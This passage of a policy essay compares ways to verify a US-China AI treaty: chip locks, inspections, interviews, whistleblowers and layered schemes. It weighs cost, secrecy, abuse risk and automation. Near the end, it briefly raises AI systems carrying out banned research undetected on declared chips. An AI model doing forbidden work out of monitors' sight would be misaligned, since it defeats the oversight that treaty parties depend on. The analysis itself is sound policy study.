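A government may also hide such an incident from other states. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries have proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This could speed up an honest warning, but whistleblowers or intelligence would have to reveal any incident a government chose to hide. MIRI's draft treaty has no general duty to report incidents with existing models, so an agreement meant to cover them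 would need to add one.

None of the schemes can do much about a criminal who downloads a free model and runs it on eight chips. Eight chips is far below the thousands that Baker and colleagues aim to oversee, and half the size of the smallest cluster the draft treaty would monitor. The treaty would let people keep using models already released, because MIRI considers it impossible to stop them, and would only limit how much further anyone could train those models. If the criminal used a company's online service instead, the company's own monitoring might detect the misuse. Otherwise, ordinary police work and defences against the attack are likely to matter more than a compliance regime.

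### Speed, cost and secrecy

Inspections could begin almost immediately under MIRI's draft, which would require states to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take about two years. Large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would be monitored long before most clusters were.

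Locked chips would take longer. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In March 2026, MIRI still described FlexHEG as a proposed design. The draft treaty cites an estimate of two to five years for chip security that could withstand a capable state with a lot to lose if caught cheating. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

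Verification must meet demanding targets even for the narrower task of confirming that chips are only running models and not training them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three options, any one of which might be enough to slow training substantially. The Verifier could account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recheck outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 percent of the channel's capacity could carry hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets.

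There is no reliable estimate of the cost of any complete regime. If a retrofitted processor cost $300, or 1 percent of the price of an H100, fitting one to each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $6 billion, not counting installation or any lost computing time. Interviews are much cheaper. If 300 employees each spent half a day a year with the Verifier, the developer would lose 150 working days a year. A layered scheme has to pay for both, although it may need less of each. The total cost of MIRI's draft would far exceed the cost of its inspectors and devices, because it would also halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI.

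Devices could protect secrets better than human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have seen. An article in Lawfare presents privacy-preserving methods, such as confidential computing, as a way for the United States and China to check each other without revealing their secrets. However, a FlexHEG processor that saves snapshots of a chip's memory may handle the model weights, so a flaw in that processor could do more damage than a careless inspector.

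MIRI's draft would reveal more to inspectors than an ideal technical scheme would. Before a medium-sized training run, the technical body's staff could examine all the code and data under supervision. The rules would bar them from taking data or storage devices away, but they could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

Daley compares AI clusters with missile silos and fermenters. A silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who checks a fermenter for weapons may therefore also learn trade secrets. An AI cluster falls between the two. It is large and easy to recognise, but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

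### Power, consent and automation

A lock on every chip would give great power to whoever controlled the rules it enforced. A government that could change those rules alone could shut down another country's AI industry. MIRI's draft would allow equipment that lets the Executive Council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China could use this equipment against the other without that country's consent, but together they could use it against a third country with no seat on the Council.

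Institutional schemes can be abused in different ways. To police a ban on some AI research, the draft would have governments interview researchers and monitor where they work. An authoritarian government could use that information against dissidents. MIRI accepts this risk but argues that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it, but much weaker for a more modest agreement, such as one that only requires risk evaluations. That kind of agreement would not need a register of researchers.

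Both kinds of scheme need the Prover's cooperation, but at different times. A state would have to let foreigners install and inspect the locks, but removing them later should leave evidence. It could stop cooperating with interviews at any time. National intelligence requires no consent, but Harack and colleagues doubt that it can reliably show in detail what another state's data centers are computing. It is more useful for checking whether a state has left a whole site out of its declaration.

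Automation would weaken the institutional scheme first, because that scheme relies on insiders to report violations, while the technical scheme's devices would still work with no staff. If each of 300 insiders had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. If AI replaced 270 of them, that chance would fall to 26 percent.

But verification devices also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. The draft treaty cites research showing that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips would need about 14 after six years, which is fewer than the treaty would monitor. This is why MIRI wants to ban research into more efficient training. The main ways to check that ban are interviews,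 whistleblowers, embedded auditors and intelligence, so the limits on hardware depend in the long run on evidence from people.

If AI systems took over that research, few researchers would be left to interview, and the Verifier would have to detect AI systems doing forbidden research on declared chips. According to the draft, this is much harder than detecting training, because it means judging what a running model is working on. None of the schemes has a good way to do this yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests training AI systems to refuse to violate agreements, but expects such training to become extremely difficult as the systems grow more capable.

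| Criterion | Locked chips | Inspections, interviews and tips | Layered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Years for versions that could resist a state | Days to months for large sites | Can start with people and add devices |
| Cost | High at first, then lower | Low to moderate, but continuous | Highest |
| Secrecy of models | Potentially excellent, if the locks are secure | Depends on what inspectors see and staff disclose | Devices can limit what inspectors need to see |
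| Risk of abuse | Control over who can compute | Surveillance of researchers and spying by inspectors | Both, unless several parties share control |
| Need for the Prover's cooperation | Mainly during installation | Continuous, except for intelligence | Continuous, with intelligence as a fallback |
| Durability | Survives the loss of staff but not rapid gains in efficiency | Weakens as AI replaces staff | Best of the three, but still exposed to both |

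### Devices first or institutions first?

Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small sites, algorithms might improve rapidly, and treaties might have to cover secret military uses of AI. Even so, they found that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. States could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

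The plan for data centers starts with equipment that records hashes of the data. The Prover would then send the data to a neutral, jointly built data center, the counterpart of the trusted cluster, where the Verifier's secret tests would run. The hashes could come from the Confidential Computing features of some existing chips, or from new network equipment that might take only months to develop. That estimate, made in July 2025, now looks optimistic, since the equipment had only reached the pilot stage by late 2026.

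Harack and colleagues consider people a useful parallel source of evidence, but too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. That unreliability is the best argument for relying mainly on devices. A closed state can choose loyal staff, watch them constantly and threaten their relatives. An agreement that relied on insiders would also be lopsided, because violations are more likely to leak from an open society than a closed one. The engineering firm Amodo argues that verification technology would let the United States and China slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

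However, a closed state can also hide a facility more easily, and locks on its declared chips would not reveal it. Waiting for perfect devices would make this problem worse. MIRI warns that delay lets chips spread to more places and gives governments time to build secret facilities.

MIRI therefore wants to start with inspectors. Critics could reply that inspectors who can't see what chips are computing may give an agreement more credibility than it deserves. The draft treaty addresses this by keeping chips switched off if nobody can verify what they are doing. The Prover would then lose money from any gap in the technology, which gives it a reason to help improve the devices. But at the rental price used earlier, the developer with 20,000 chips would lose $960,000 a day, and few governments would accept such losses across a whole industry unless they were very frightened.

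In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They want governments to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims and to develop the methods through research that both countries trust. They also caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more testing.

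Joint testing could begin before any treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests to find out what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

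The order matters less if governments start inspections and device development at the same time. Inspectors can register the large clusters now, and engineers will need the same access anyway to install and test their devices. Governments would be making a mistake if they promised early on that inspectors alone can enforce a rule about what the chips compute.

### Problems that layering can create

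Adding channels raises costs and produces more false alarms. MIRI's limit is 20 challenge inspections a year, so if satellites, informants and customs records produced 40 plausible but mistaken leads about one country, the Verifier could use up its inspections on half of them. A cheating state could plant false leads to make this happen. Cheaper checks, such as requests for documents or more satellite images, would have to rule out most leads before anyone asked for an inspection.

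Additional layers may also share a weakness. Harack and colleagues suggest running their chip-based and network-based systems in parallel so that each would have a separate basis for trust. But both would send their data to the same neutral data center, and anyone who compromised it could approve false results from both systems or leak both sides' secrets. Two neutral data centers with different equipment and staff would be safer, though countries may struggle to agree on even one.

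A long list of layers can create false confidence. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with six layers, but only the three that rely on people are close to ready. Even if all six were working, only those three would be likely to reveal a concealed incident. A government that told its public it had six layers of verification would give a misleading impression of its chances of detecting one. It would be more honest to publish a separate estimate of the chance of detection for each type of violation.

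The hardest objection is that some channels can damage others. The UN inspections in Iraq lost much of their standing after American intelligence used them for spying. With AI, the damage could happen more gradually, through the cycle of fear, restricted access and doubt that Daley describes. Domestic politics can speed up this cycle, because opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

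Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else. As further precautions, Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centers beside sensitive military equipment, and MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

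But the draft also requires the technical body to give everything it receives to the American and Chinese verification efforts, which would build on their intelligence services. MIRI's reason is understandable because neither country is likely to trust a summary written by someone else. The neutral data center is a better compromise for records of computation, because each government could send its own tests there without taking the other's data home. The center would not work for an engineer's tip or an interview, which a person has to hear and judge.
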